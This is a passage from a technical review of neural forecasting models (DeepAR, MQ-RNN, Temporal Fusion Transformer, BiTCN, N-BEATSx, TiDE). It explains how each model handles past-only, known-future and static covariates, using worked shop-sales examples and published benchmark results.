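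Salinas and colleagues ran this comparison on real data by shuffling DeepAR's draws within each time step, which left each week's forecast unchanged but broke the links between weeks. For nine-week totals, the quantiles became less reliable, and the quantile loss at the 0.9 level rose by 10%.

### Item age, calendar and scale

DeepAR's standard covariates are the item's age and the position in the calendar. Age is the number of steps since the item's first observation. Training windows can start before a product went on sale, with zeros filling the missing history, so the network can learn from the age how new products usually develop. The calendar covariates are the hour and the day of the week for hourly data, and the week of the year for weekly data. Each is a single increasing number rather than a set of indicators, so the network has to learn that Sunday and Monday are adjacent. Because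 the training windows start at many different dates, the network can get information about the date only from the calendar covariates.

Each item also has a category, such as clothing, which the network converts into a short list of learned numbers called an embedding. The network can also take in prices and promotions if their future values are available.

DeepAR's average quantile loss was 15% lower than the strongest earlier method's on 534,884 Amazon products, 23% lower on a subset of 39,700 of them, and 6% lower on 1,046 car parts. The paper lists only age, calendar and category inputs for these experiments, so the gains don't show whether promotion or price inputs help.

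The Amazon products differ in sales by several orders of magnitude, which a single network handles badly. DeepAR divides each item's past sales by a scale factor,

ν = 1 + (average sales over the history the network reads)

and multiplies the predicted mean by ν at the end. With average sales of 100, the shop's 112 becomes 112/101, or about 1.11. A shop ten times as large that sold 1,120 would have an input of about 1.12. The two shops look almost identical to the network, so it predicts almost the same relative effect for a promotion, about 40% in each. This suits a chain where promotions work in proportion to size. It is a poor fit for a promotion that adds 40 units everywhere.

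DeepAR also samples training windows with probability proportional to ν, because the few best-selling products would otherwise appear too rarely. A version without scaling or weighted sampling had a 52% higher loss on the Amazon subset and a 9% higher one on the full set.

### Covariates that stop at today

The recurrence cannot run unless it has z(T+1), z(T+2) and z(T+3) as inputs. Amazon's SageMaker version of DeepAR requires each covariate to cover the target's history plus the horizon, and it allows gaps in the target but not in the covariates, according to AWS's *Use the SageMaker AI DeepAR forecasting algorithm*. *Forecasting Time Series*, the model list for the open-source library AutoGluon, shows that DeepAR accepts static and known-future covariates but not past-only ones. Requiring future covariate values also makes scenario-based forecasts possible, according to AWS's *How the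 DeepAR Algorithm Works*.

Past-only covariates such as footfall need a workaround. One is to drop the covariate, which does little harm to accuracy unless it drives the target. Bruneau, Fiorelli and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Intraday Power Output by a Set of PV Systems*, measured how much accuracy fell without a useful covariate at 119 solar installations in Luxembourg. They gave DeepAR a physical model's power forecasts, computed from weather forecasts, as known-future covariates for the next 24 hours. DeepAR's mean absolute error was 6.7% of an installation's capacity with these covariates and 9.3% without them. The physical model alone had an error of 8.0%, and a simple baseline that adjusts the previous day's output for the sun's position had an error of 10.1%.

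The same experiment shows a second workaround, which is to forecast the covariate first. Weather services already do this for sunshine, but nobody publishes a forecast of the shop's footfall, so the shop would have to build one. Because Bruneau and colleagues trained the network on forecasts rather than measurements, it could learn to correct them. One building had a double-pitched roof that the physical model did not account for, and DeepAR removed the resulting shift. But DeepAR could also give the covariate too little weight. On one day it missed a sudden peak that the physical model had predicted and stayed close to the pattern of the preceding days.

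A third workaround, also available in regressions, is to lag the covariate by at least the length of the horizon, so the network uses only old values. In a three-day forecast, today's footfall has no influence until T+3, and with a 28-day horizon every reading is at least four weeks old when the network uses it.

The fourth is joint prediction, where the network predicts the covariates together with the target at each step and feeds all the predictions back in at the next. This needs no second model or lag, but the network has to use part of its capacity to predict footfall, and errors in those predictions carry into the sales forecast.

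### Does joint prediction work?

Davies (2024), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of predicting covariates in LSTM Networks*, tested joint prediction under very favourable conditions. He constructed covariates for four public datasets from the target's own future. The first, second and third covariates at time t were the target's values one, two and three steps later. He then added noise to set the correlation between each covariate and the future value it stood for. The networks had two LSTM layers of 40 cells and were trained with teacher forcing.

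The table gives the results as sMAPE, a percentage error that divides each miss by the average of forecast and outcome. Lower is better.

| Dataset and horizon | No covariates | Three covariates, correlation 1 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 12 months | 17.5 | 13.5 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Traffic, 8 weeks | 12.8 | 9.6 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Tourism, 24 months | 21.5 | 23.1 | 27.6 | 28.1 |
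| Electricity, 168 hours | 34.1 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 31.5 |

Perfect covariates cut the error by about a quarter on the two datasets with the shortest horizons. At a correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent for a real covariate, the benefit vanished on the hospital data, and the tourism forecasts got much worse. The electricity row is hard to interpret because this network forecast electricity badly with or without covariates. A second LSTM, which read a whole season of values at each step, had an error of 21.2 without covariates and 23.0 with three covariates at a correlation of 0.9. Davies gives confidence intervals only for the models without covariates, so small differences in the table mean little.

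The horizon explains much of the pattern. With three covariates, the network has information about only the next three steps. After that, it has to predict the covariates, which amounts to predicting the target even further ahead. Davies saw errors start to accumulate one step later for each covariate added. On every dataset except traffic, covariates with a correlation of 0.9 or less lost their advantage after three or four steps.

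Davies also checked whether the LSTM used covariate values from earlier steps. He removed the second covariate, which left the third covariate from the step before as the only clue to the target two steps ahead. The errors stayed close to those with all three covariates, so the hidden state had carried the value forward. The shop's network needs the same ability to store yesterday's promotion.

Davies used artificial covariates, did not tune the networks, and did not compare joint prediction with the lag workaround. For a three-step forecast, a lag would have done better by construction, because lagging the third covariate by three steps puts each of the three answers directly into the input and leaves the network no covariate to predict.

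### What the recurrence gains and costs

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so it needs no more parameters to forecast a year than a week. In principle, it can keep forecasting for as long as it has covariates, but software can limit this. According to AWS's *DeepAR Hyperparameters*, the horizon is fixed at training and the trained model cannot forecast beyond it. The set of covariates is also fixed, and Meyer and colleagues note that changing their number requires retraining.

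Forecasts over long horizons are slow and less accurate, and AWS advises against horizons of more than 400 steps. Each step needs the value sampled at the previous step, so the steps of a path cannot run in parallel. With 200 paths, a 48-day forecast for the 1,115 Rossmann stores takes about 10.7 million network steps. MQ-RNN and the Temporal Fusion Transformer also use recurrent layers, but they predict the whole horizon directly, without the sampling loop.

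The network's memory also fades. If the gate f averages 0.9, only about 5% of a stored value is left after 28 steps. AWS's version therefore adds lagged sales as inputs, which for daily data come from one to four weeks earlier and from a year earlier. The shop's problem then recurs over these longer gaps. If the shop ran a promotion on this date last year, the lagged sales value is 40 units too high. The documentation describes lags only for the target, so the user has to add last year's promotion as a covariate, or the network cannot separate a promotion from a busy season.

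### DeepAR in recent benchmarks

In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) compared their pretrained forecaster with 20 other methods on fev-bench. DeepAR had a skill score of 17.5% for point forecasts and 29.1% for quantiles, compared with 35.5% and 47.3% for Chronos-2. DeepAR was also the slowest method, with a median runtime of about 1,100 seconds including training, compared with 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2, which needs no training on the task.

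On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 tasks with mostly high-frequency data and long horizons, DeepAR's point forecasts had a 34% larger error than the seasonal naive forecast did. On Chronos-Bench-II, whose series are short, DeepAR's error was 18% smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's. Errors that accumulate over long horizons would produce this pattern, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

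Recurrent networks do better when the target depends almost entirely on covariates. Ansari and colleagues also forecast a year of river flow in 1,582 German catchments, given that year's rainfall, radiation and temperature. They scored the forecasts by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average flow. Chronos-2 had a median of 0.15 without the weather and 0.68 with it, while an ensemble of LSTMs trained on these catchments reached 0.90. The LSTMs took in the weather and static properties such as soil and elevation but not past river flow, so they had no predictions to feed back and could not accumulate errors that way. Chronos-2 matched the LSTMs only after further training on the same rivers.

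## What do separate encoders for past and future add?

DeepAR cannot take footfall, because it needs the same inputs at every step and the shop has no footfall figures for future days. Other forecasters use two networks. An encoder condenses everything the shop has recorded up to today into a list of numbers, and a decoder combines that list with the known-future covariates to produce the forecast. Only the encoder takes footfall as input, so nobody has to predict it.

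### MQ-RNN

Wen, Torkkola and colleagues (2017), in *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster*, describe MQ-RNN, a model of this kind that they developed at Amazon. Its encoder is an LSTM that updates its hidden state once per past day:

h(t) = g( h(t−1), y(t), x(t), z(t), s )

The decoder consists of two small feed-forward networks, which have no memory and simply turn one list of numbers into another. The global network receives the encoder's last state and all the future covariates at once. It produces one context, a short list of numbers, for each future day, and a general context c₀ for the whole horizon:

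( c(1), …, c(H), c₀ ) = global( h(T), z(T+1..T+H) )

The local network then runs once for each future day and outputs that day's quantiles:

ŷ(T+k) = local( c(k), c₀, z(T+k) )

It has the same weights for every k, so whatever it learns from promotions two days ahead also applies to promotions three days ahead.

In the shop example, the encoder has to pass on only today's deviation of 12 units. The global network can turn this into contexts c(k) of 6, 3 and 1.5, and the local network can then compute 100 + 40·z + c(k).

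| Day | Context c(k) | Promotion (z) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| T+1 | 6 | 0 | 106 |
| T+2 | 3 | 1 | 143 |
| T+3 | 1.5 | 0 | 101.5 |

These forecasts match those of the regression with ARIMA errors. The decoder never receives predicted sales as input, so the 143 units at T+2 cannot inflate the forecast for T+3. A recurrent forecaster had to store the promotion's effect from one forecast day to the next to get the same result.

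Wen and colleagues send future covariates to the global network, even though the local network already receives those of the day it forecasts, because a distant event, such as a holiday, can affect sales on the days before it. If the shop's customers put off purchases until the promotion, sales at T+1 would depend on z(T+2), which the local network doesn't receive when it forecasts T+1.

Predicting quantiles directly has a drawback when the shop needs a total. MQ-RNN predicts separate quantiles for each day and no sample paths, so its forecast doesn't include how the days are related. Adding the three daily 0.9 quantiles gives about 387 units, while the 0.9 quantile of the three-day total is about 378.

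### Training at every date

MQ-RNN's training method, forking-sequences, attaches a copy of the decoder to every day of the history and scores all the forecasts in one pass. The usual approach cuts each series at a random date and trains on what follows. With a three-day forecast horizon, a year of daily sales has 362 days to forecast from. Cutting the series at each of them and encoding from the first day every time would take about 65,700 encoder steps, while forking takes 362. *MQTransformer* (2020) builds its model on MQ-RNN's framework because forking makes training on millions of samples practical.

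Wen and colleagues tested variants of their model, each with one feature changed, on weekly sales of about 60,000 Amazon products. They trained on data from before 2016 and forecast up to 52 weeks ahead from every week of that year. The version without forking trained less stably and forecast worse. A version that assumed a log-normal distribution gave 80% ranges almost twice as wide. A recursive version did no worse than the others at long horizons, which they had not expected, although its forecasts were usually flat. The paper plots the errors on rescaled axes, so it is unclear how much the versions differed. No variant removed the covariates or the separate decoder.

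MQ-RNN was also tested on two tasks from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014, after the competition had ended. One was to forecast hourly electricity demand for a month. Temperatures from 25 weather stations were available for the past only, and the only future inputs were calendar variables. MQ-RNN's average quantile loss was 7.43, against 7.45 for the competition's winner. The other task was to forecast the next day's hourly prices, with demand forecasts available for that day. MQ-RNN's loss was 2.63, against the winner's 2.72. With light tuning the model matched specialists, but its 0.3% lead on the demand task is too small to mean much.

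### Variable selection in the Temporal Fusion Transformer

The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) of Lim and colleagues keeps past and future separate and adds a mechanism for weighting the covariates. It first turns every variable at every time step into a vector of length d, which was between 160 and 320 in the paper's experiments. It uses embeddings for categories such as the weekday and a linear layer for numbers such as the price.

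TFT repeats one building block throughout, the gated residual network or GRN. It takes a vector a and, optionally, a context vector c:

η = W₁·ELU( W₂a + W₃c + b₂ ) + b₁

GRN(a, c) = LayerNorm( a + σ(W₄η + b₄) ⊙ (W₅η + b₅) )

The W's and b's are learned weights. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and levels off for large negative ones. σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and LayerNorm rescales the result. The σ term works as a gate, like those in an LSTM. When it is close to 0, only a gets through, so the block can skip the nonlinear processing where the data don't require it.

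Variable selection uses these blocks to give each variable a weight. Let ξⱼ(t) be the vector of variable j at time t, Ξ(t) all those vectors joined together, and c_s a context vector computed from the static covariates. Then

v(t) = softmax( GRN( Ξ(t), c_s ) )

ξ̃(t) = Σⱼ vⱼ(t) · GRNⱼ( ξⱼ(t) )

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The second line passes each variable through its own GRN and sums the outputs using these weights. TFT has three selection networks, one each for static, past and future inputs. The past network weighs sales, footfall and earlier promotions, and the future network weighs only known-future covariates.

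Suppose the shop adds the weekday as a second known-future covariate, although its sales have no weekly pattern. With vectors of length 2 and made-up numbers, the step for the promotion day, T+2, could look like this:

| Covariate | Score | Weight | Processed vector | Weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 2 | 0.88 | (2.0, 0.1) | (1.76, 0.09) |
| Weekday | 0 | 0.12 | (0.5, 1.0) | (0.06, 0.12) |
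| Sum | | 1 | | (1.82, 0.21) |

The promotion's weight is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88. The later layers receive only the weighted sum, (1.82, 0.21), which reflects little of the weekday. The selection network computes new weights for every day and every series, so on a day without a promotion the two covariates might get 0.5 each.

### From the selected inputs to a forecast

TFT puts static covariates through their own selection step, then uses four GRNs to turn them into four context vectors. One is the c_s in the selection formula, which lets the model weight holidays differently for a city-centre shop than for a suburban one. Two more set the starting hidden state and memory of the LSTM. After the LSTM, a GRN that processes every time step takes the fourth as an input.

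The LSTM's encoder reads the selected vectors of the past days, and its decoder continues from there through the selected vectors of the future days. The LSTM outputs one vector per time step, in the same format for past and future, although the inputs differ. The paper's retail task has 121 time steps, which cover 90 days of history, the day of the forecast and 30 future days.

An attention layer then connects distant days directly. For each future day τ it computes

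β(τ) = Σₙ α(n, τ)·θ(n)

where θ(n) is the vector of an earlier position n and α(n, τ) is its weight. The weights come from a softmax over scores of how well each position matches day τ. A forecast for a promotion day can draw on a promotion 60 days ago this way, whereas an LSTM would have to carry that memory through 60 updates. Standard attention runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel on different versions of θ. TFT's heads share one version and average their weights, which leaves a single weight per pair of days that an analyst can plot. For the electricity and traffic data in the paper, the plots peak at daily intervals, and for retail at weekly ones.

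Another GRN processes the result, and a linear layer turns its output into the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles for each future day. Gated connections around the LSTM and the attention layer let the network bypass either one.

TFT's attention cannot use later time steps, so the forecast for T+1 cannot take into account a promotion at T+2. This restriction isn't needed to prevent leakage, because the future positions contain only known-future covariates. It can reduce accuracy, as Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) found in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* when they forecast a German grid operator's hourly load a week ahead. TFT made large errors just before Christmas, when the forecasts for the first days could not use the holiday flags of the later ones. Its root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight than the MAE does, was 391 MW,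 compared with 387 MW for XGBoost and 263 MW for a plain Transformer. TFT's results also varied more between training runs, but the plain Transformer beat it in all five.

### What each component contributes

Lim and colleagues measured how much each of TFT's components contributes by replacing them one at a time and retraining. They used four datasets: hourly electricity use by 370 customers, occupancy of San Francisco motorways, daily sales at the grocery chain Favorita, and the volatility of 31 stock indices.

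| Component | Replacement | Average rise in loss at the 0.9 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder and decoder | Standard codes for each position in time | Over 6% |
| Attention weights computed for each forecast | One learned set of weights | Over 6% |
| Selection weights computed for each day | One learned coefficient per variable | Over 4.1% |
| Static context vectors | Static inputs joined to every time step | Over 2.6% |
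| Gates | An ungated layer | 1.9% |

The effects varied widely around these averages. Removing either the LSTM or attention raised the loss by more than 20% on some datasets, but on the electricity data, removing the LSTM lowered the loss at the 0.5 quantile. Lim and colleagues suggest that the daily pattern dominates there, so direct attention to previous days is enough. They recommend treating the LSTM as a setting to tune.

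One learned coefficient per variable can already reduce the influence of a useless covariate, so the 4.1% for variable selection measures only the gain from changing the weights from day to day. That gain was largest on the electricity data, which have four past inputs, and not on Favorita, which has eleven. All the replacements also used settings tuned for the full model, which probably exaggerates the losses a little.

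None of these experiments merges the past and future inputs, so the evidence for separating them comes from comparisons between whole models. In the Favorita data, the number of transactions and the oil price are past-only covariates. DeepAR needs future values for both, so Lim and colleagues filled them in with the last available value. At the 0.5 quantile, DeepAR's loss was 0.574, MQ-RNN's was 0.379, and TFT's was slightly lower than MQ-RNN's. On the electricity data, which have no past-only covariates, DeepAR's loss was slightly lower than MQ-RNN's (0.075 against 0.077).

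We would expect that pattern if separate networks help mainly with past-only covariates, but it isn't proof. Freezing the oil price and the transaction count for 30 days may hurt DeepAR more than dropping them would, and Lim and colleagues did not test dropping them. MQ-RNN also clearly beat DeepAR on the traffic data, again without past-only covariates. Lim and colleagues think direct models did better there because the target's distribution is skewed, so a normal distribution fits it badly.

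### Do selection weights measure importance?

Many users choose TFT because its selection weights seem to show which covariates matter. On Favorita, the median weights among the past inputs were 0.32 for sales, 0.14 for national holidays, 0.08 for the oil price and 0.03 for transactions. Among the future inputs, they were 0.22 for national holidays and 0.17 for promotions. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025), a study of river flow, also calls explainability possibly TFT's key advantage and uses the weights to rank rainfall first, sunlight next and temperature well below.

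One reason for caution is that a softmax weight is a share, so it depends on which other variables are included. If the promotion flag is the shop's only known-future covariate, its weight is 1 every day, whether or not there is a promotion. In Lim and colleagues' electricity data, the customer's identifier is the only static input, so its weight is 1.000.

A variable's effect also depends on how the later layers use the vector that its weight multiplies. In the shop's selection step, the weekday has a weight of only 0.12. But if the later layers used only the second number of the sum, the weekday would contribute 0.12, more than the promotion's 0.09.

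Covariates with overlapping information split the selection weight among them. *OmniTFT* (2025), on forecasting the vital signs of intensive-care patients, compares total weights for groups of variables because many closely related inputs spread out the selection weights. The river study used three records of the same rainfall, and each would probably have had a larger weight without the other two. A covariate such as promotions can also appear in both the past and future lists, and TFT has no rule for combining its two weights.

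Hertel and colleagues tested whether TFT's weights match the covariates' true contributions. They generated 120,000 artificial load series from a formula with daily, weekly and yearly patterns, holidays, a multiplier that strengthened or weakened the pattern, and two covariates of pure noise. They then computed each covariate's contribution to the formula's output with SHAP, which averages how much the output changes when a covariate is added to each possible subset of the others. TFT forecast these series as accurately as any model in the comparison, but the true contributions did not resemble its past weights, its future weights or any linear combination of the two. TFT also gave some weight to the noise covariates.

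The result has limits, because Hertel and colleagues were promoting their own explainable model and acknowledge that the right answer depends on how importance is defined. Still, a modeller who wants to know whether footfall helps should train the model with and without it and compare the errors. The selection weights are at best a hint about which covariate to test first.

### Two convolutional networks

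Sprangers, Schelter and de Rijke (2021), in *Parameter-efficient deep probabilistic forecasting*, built a much smaller model, BiTCN, from convolutions. A convolution computes each output as a weighted sum of a few time steps, with the same weights everywhere in the series. In a stack of layers, each layer spaces its inputs twice as far apart as the one below. With k inputs per output and N layers, the stack reaches

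1 + (k − 1)·(2^N − 1)

time steps. Nine inputs and five layers reach 249 steps. Unlike an LSTM, a convolution can process all the steps of a training series in parallel.

For each day, BiTCN's backward stack encodes past sales and covariates, and its forward stack encodes only future covariates. A final layer combines their outputs to predict a distribution for that day. When the shop forecasts T+1, the forward stack includes the promotion at T+2, which TFT's attention would leave out.

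BiTCN does not solve the problem of past-only covariates, however. Sprangers and colleagues assume that every covariate is known in advance. Their forward stack lets the model use future covariate values, but the model still predicts each day's sales from the sales of all earlier days, so beyond the first day it depends on its own predictions.

One experiment measured the value of the forward stack by removing it and retraining the model on four datasets. The table shows the mean quantile loss (lower is better).

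| Dataset | With the forward stack | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| Traffic | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| Favorita | 0.347 | 0.366 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.232 | 0.232 |

Only the 5% gain on Favorita is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. Favorita is also the only one of the four datasets with informative future covariates, such as holidays and promotions, while the others have little beyond the calendar. Sprangers and colleagues call the effect relatively limited. But the backward stack also reads covariates, so the smaller model still had some covariate information, and the experiment is better evidence about the value of looking ahead than about covariates in general.

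### Adding a covariate decoder to an existing model

Several strong forecasters have no input for covariates. N-BEATS, which the second-placed M5 team used to forecast Walmart's higher-level totals, takes in only past sales. *Effectively Leveraging Exogenous Information Across Neural Forecasters* (Potapczynski, Olivares and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate decoder that can be attached to such a network. The decoder reads the covariates over time with structured state-space layers, which carry a hidden state forward as an LSTM does but update it linearly. Feed-forward networks then learn how the covariates relate to one another. The paper reports notable improvements across several datasets from attaching the decoder to N-BEATS, NHITS, PatchTST and S4, which have quite different designs. This approach suits a team that wants to add promotions to a forecaster it already trusts without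 switching to TFT.

### The price of a place for everything

TFT accepts all three types of covariate and lets the modeller include covariates of doubtful value at limited risk, but each variable makes the model larger. By the paper's formulas, each variable has its own GRN with four d × d weight matrices. At d = 240, the setting for Favorita, that is about 230,000 weights per variable, or about 6.5 million for the 28 static, past and future inputs, before counting the selection networks, the LSTM and attention. BiTCN has about 66,000 parameters in total on Favorita. The MQ-RNN that Sprangers and colleagues trained on the same data had 1.9 million parameters and a slightly higher loss than BiTCN.

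TFT also takes a lot of tuning. Lim and colleagues chose its settings from a grid of 2,646 combinations, testing 60 random ones for most datasets and 240 for the small volatility dataset. The best electricity model trained for just over six hours on one GPU. If all 60 trials had taken that long, the search would have used about 15 days of GPU time. In Hertel and colleagues' experiments, TFT took six to seven times as long to train as the plain Transformer that beat it on the real load data.

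Finally, training fixes the list of covariates, as it does for DeepAR. TFT's selection network takes the joined vectors of all variables as input, so its weight matrices fit only that number of variables. MQ-RNN's global network has the same restriction and also fixes the horizon, since it reads the covariates of all H future days as one list. If the shop starts a loyalty scheme and wants to use the number of new members as a covariate, it needs enough history from the scheme to retrain the network.

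## What happens when everything is joined in one fixed-size window?

The simplest way to give a network covariates is to put them in one long list with the past values of the series and feed the list to an ordinary feed-forward network. Researchers call this flattening. It needs no recurrence, attention or separate encoders for past and future. The network reads a fixed number of past steps and predicts a fixed number of future steps, so each input always has the same place in the list and the same weights.

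### Counting the inputs

With P past-only, F known-future and S static covariates, the list contains

L + P·L + F·(L + H) + S

numbers. The first L are past values of the target. Each past-only covariate adds another L. Each known-future covariate adds L + H, because the network reads its values over the history and over the forecast period. Each static covariate adds one.

Suppose a model reads a week of hourly electricity prices (L = 168), predicts the next day (H = 24) and uses ten known-future covariates. The joined input has 168 + 10 × (168 + 24) = 2,088 numbers, and only 168 of them, or 8%, are prices. If the first layer has 512 units, each connected to every input, it needs 2,088 × 512 = 1,069,056 weights. An eleventh covariate would add about 98,000 more, whether or not it helps the forecast.

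### The shop in one linear layer

If the shop's model reads seven days and predicts three, its input is a list of 17 numbers, made up of seven past sales figures, seven past promotion flags and three future promotion flags. A single linear layer is enough here. It computes each forecast as an intercept plus a weighted sum of the 17 inputs, and the correct weights come from the equations for regression with ARIMA errors.

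| Input | Weight for T+1 | Weight for T+2 | Weight for T+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's sales | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Today's promotion flag | −20 | −10 | −5 |
| Flag for T+1 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag for T+2 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Flag for T+3 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The other 12 inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intercept | 50 | 75 | 87.5 |

For tomorrow, the layer computes 50 + 0.5 × 112 = 106. The weight of −20 corrects for a promotion today, a correction ARMAX lacks. The other two columns give 143 and 101.5, the same forecasts as the regression.

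The promotion's effect of 40 appears three times in the table. The layer doesn't link the weight on tomorrow's flag to the weight on the flag for the day after, so it has to learn the same effect separately for each day of the horizon. It has 54 numbers to estimate, compared with three for the regression.

For the shop, flattening the inputs reduces accuracy only modestly. With a year of records and promotions on one day in ten, the three estimates of the 40 would differ slightly, each with a standard error of 1.5 to 1.8 units. The 14 weights per output that should be zero would come out as small random numbers and add about 4% to the squared error. A linear layer for the hourly price model would do much worse. It would have 2,088 weights per output and only about 8,600 training windows in a year of data, so estimation noise alone would add a quarter or more to the squared error. Flattened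 models therefore need many series to learn from, or training methods that constrain the weights.

The effects of rare events are the hardest to learn. Christmas falls on the first day of the horizon in one training window and on the second day in another. Each position has its own weights, so each weight gets one Christmas example per shop per year.

A linear layer has to add the same amount to its forecast on every promotion day, say 40 units. *Long-term Forecasting with TiDE* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) reports that one successful linear forecaster left out calendar covariates because they made its forecasts worse. Hidden layers can make a promotion's effect depend on the weekday or on recent sales.

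### Blocks and coefficients in N-BEATSx

N-BEATS, the network that forecasts from past values of the target alone, is a chain of small feed-forward networks called blocks. Olivares, Challu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables*, added covariates to it and called the result N-BEATSx. Each block reads the target's window and, if the modeller chooses, the covariates X as well. It computes two short lists of coefficients and multiplies them by tables of patterns, V:

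θ_back, θ_for = network( y_in, X )

backcast = V_back · θ_back

forecast = V_for · θ_for

The backcast is the part of the history that the block accounts for. The next block receives y_in minus the backcast. The final forecast is the sum of all the blocks' forecasts.

In the interpretable version, the modeller fixes the patterns in V. One group of blocks, called a stack, uses powers of time and produces a trend. A second uses sine and cosine waves and produces a seasonal pattern. The third stack uses the covariates themselves as patterns, so its forecast is

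θ₁·X₁ + θ₂·X₂ + …

This is a regression on the future covariates, except that the network computes new coefficients for every window. For the shop, the parts could be as follows.

| Day | Trend stack | Exogenous stack | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| T+1 | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| T+2 | 103 | 40 | 143 |
| T+3 | 101.5 | 0 | 101.5 |

The trend stack can fit its column exactly because a quadratic curve passes through any three points. The exogenous stack needs only one coefficient, 40, for all three days, instead of repeating it as the linear layer does. But a covariate's coefficient cannot change within the horizon, so in a 24-hour price forecast, a gigawatt of wind power lowers the price by the same amount at 3 a.m. as at 6 p.m.

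A second version, called generic, drops these interpretable parts. One stack outputs an unconstrained value for each hour, and another passes the covariates through a convolutional network and uses the output as its patterns. Olivares and colleagues found that the interpretable version was not significantly less accurate.

The interpretable parts still do not fully isolate each covariate's effect. Every block receives the covariates as input, so the trend and seasonal coefficients may also depend on them. Electricity demand, for example, has a daily cycle too, so a seasonal stack that runs first may capture part of demand's effect on the price.

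### Electricity prices with and without covariates

Electricity prices suit this design well. In a day-ahead market, a single auction sets all 24 hourly prices for the next day at once, so a forecaster always has to predict 24 values.

Olivares and colleagues used five public datasets from *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020). Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues assembled these datasets because earlier studies were hard to compare. Many of those studies tested a new model on a few weeks from one market, and one used a single day. Each dataset has six years of hourly prices, with the last two years reserved for testing, and two known-future covariates, mostly forecasts of demand and generation that are available the day before. These markets are still commonly used for testing, and Hu and Ai also forecast prices in five of them in *Exogenous Dropout* (2026).

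The table shows the mean absolute error in euros per megawatt-hour (dollars for PJM, the American market). The last column shows how much the same covariates reduced the error of a simple linear autoregression.

| Market | Covariates | N-BEATS, no covariates | N-BEATSx, generic | Reduction | Reduction, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | Demand, wind | 2.08 | 1.58 | 24% | 11% |
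| PJM | Demand in the system and in one zone | 3.49 | 2.91 | 17% | 8% |
| Belgium | Demand, French generation | 6.84 | 5.95 | 13% | 0% |
| France | Demand, French generation | 4.74 | 3.81 | 20% | 2% |
| Germany | Demand, wind and solar | 5.31 | 3.31 | 38% | 24% |

Covariates helped the network in every market and helped it more than they helped the linear model. The difference is clearest in Belgium, where the linear model gained nothing, probably because prices rise steeply with demand when supply is short and a single linear coefficient cannot capture that curve. Both models gained most in Germany, probably because wind and solar output strongly affects prices there. The two networks also differ slightly in layout, so covariates may not explain the whole gap between them.

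Using the covariates mattered more than using a neural network. LEAR, a linear regression with many inputs and a penalty that sets unhelpful coefficients to zero, used the covariates and beat N-BEATS, which did not use them, in all five markets. N-BEATSx improved on LEAR by 3% to 9%. It beat a plain feed-forward network with the same covariates by only about 2.5% on average, and the plain network was slightly ahead in Belgium and PJM.

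Olivares and colleagues illustrate the interpretable version of N-BEATSx with 18 December 2017, a day of unusually high demand and prices in the Nordic market. The network without covariates underestimated prices, while N-BEATSx attributed much of the rise to the demand forecast. They chose this day because the difference was so visible, and it was smaller on most days.

### TiDE compresses each day's covariates first

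TiDE, the model of Das and colleagues, keeps the flattened window but makes it smaller. It works in four steps, written here with z for the known-future covariates and s for the static ones:

z̃(t) = project( z(t) ), for every past and future step t

e = encoder( past y, all z̃, s )

( d(1), …, d(H) ) = decoder( e )

ŷ(T+k) = temporal( d(k), z̃(T+k) )

The first step reduces the covariates of each time step to a few numbers, using the same small network at every step. Das and colleagues used four numbers per step in all their experiments. For the hourly price model, this cuts the encoder's input from 2,088 numbers to 168 + 4 × 192 = 936. A first layer of 512 units then needs about 479,000 weights instead of 1.07 million. An eleventh covariate would not enlarge the encoder's input. But if many covariates matter independently in the same hour, four numbers may not be enough to represent them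 all.

The encoder and decoder are feed-forward networks. The decoder produces a short vector d(k) for each future step, and a final temporal decoder combines it with the covariates of the same day. Das and colleagues call this a "highway" from a day's covariates to its forecast. In the shop, d(k) could be 6, 3 and 1.5, and the temporal decoder could then compute 100 + 40·z + d. The temporal decoder uses the same weights for every day, as MQ-RNN's local network does, so TiDE has to learn the 40 only once. Finally, the model adds a linear function of the past target values, so it can always produce a simple linear forecast.

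Das and colleagues tested the temporal decoder on hourly electricity use with artificial events added. Some events multiplied a customer's consumption by about three for 24 hours, and others cut it to less than half. Noisy covariates marked when each event happened. After one pass through the training data, the full model was only slightly better than a version without the temporal decoder during events. The gap was larger in the hours after an event, when the version without the decoder made larger errors. It had probably not yet learned to discount the event in its history, which is also how ARMAX fails after a promotion. Das and colleagues show these results only in plots, without error figures. Because the test stops after one pass, it is evidence that the temporal decoder speeds up learning, but not that it improves the finished model.

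### TiDE on the Walmart data

Das and colleagues also forecast the 30,490 product-store series of the M5 competition. The competition's score divides the error for each series by the typical size of its past day-to-day changes, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Covariates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TiDE | Dates, events, food-benefit days, product and store identity | 0.611 |
| TiDE | Dates only | 0.637 |
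| DeepAR | Same as the first row | 0.789 |
| PatchTST | None | 0.976 |

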